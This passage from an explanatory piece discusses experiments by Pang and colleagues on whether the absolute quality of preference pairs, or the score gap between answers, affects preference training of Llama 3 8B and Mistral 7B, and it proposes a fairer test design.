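| Llama 3 8B, adjusted for length | 3.73% | 2.68% | 2.88% |
| Mistral 7B, win rate | 1.24% | 2.42% | 1.93% |
| Mistral 7B, adjusted for length | 2.39% | 4.20% | 3.27% |

Low-quality pairs did slightly better with Llama and high-quality pairs with Mistral. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Pang and colleagues conclude that absolute quality has a slight positive effect, but only the Mistral results support this.

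The test also paired answers with identical scores, which removed the difference that training on comparisons needs and made the "chosen" label close to arbitrary. A model may learn little from such labels, however good or bad the answers are. In a separate experiment with 5,000 pairs at each of three levels of difficulty, Pang and colleagues found that pairs with wider score gaps gave better results.

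A fairer test would keep the score gap constant and change only the overall level, for example by comparing pairs scored 2 and 4 with pairs scored 7 and 9. It would also need people or programs to check the answers for errors. Language models assigned the scores in Pang and colleagues' data, so the high-quality pairs could have included polished answers with hidden mistakes.
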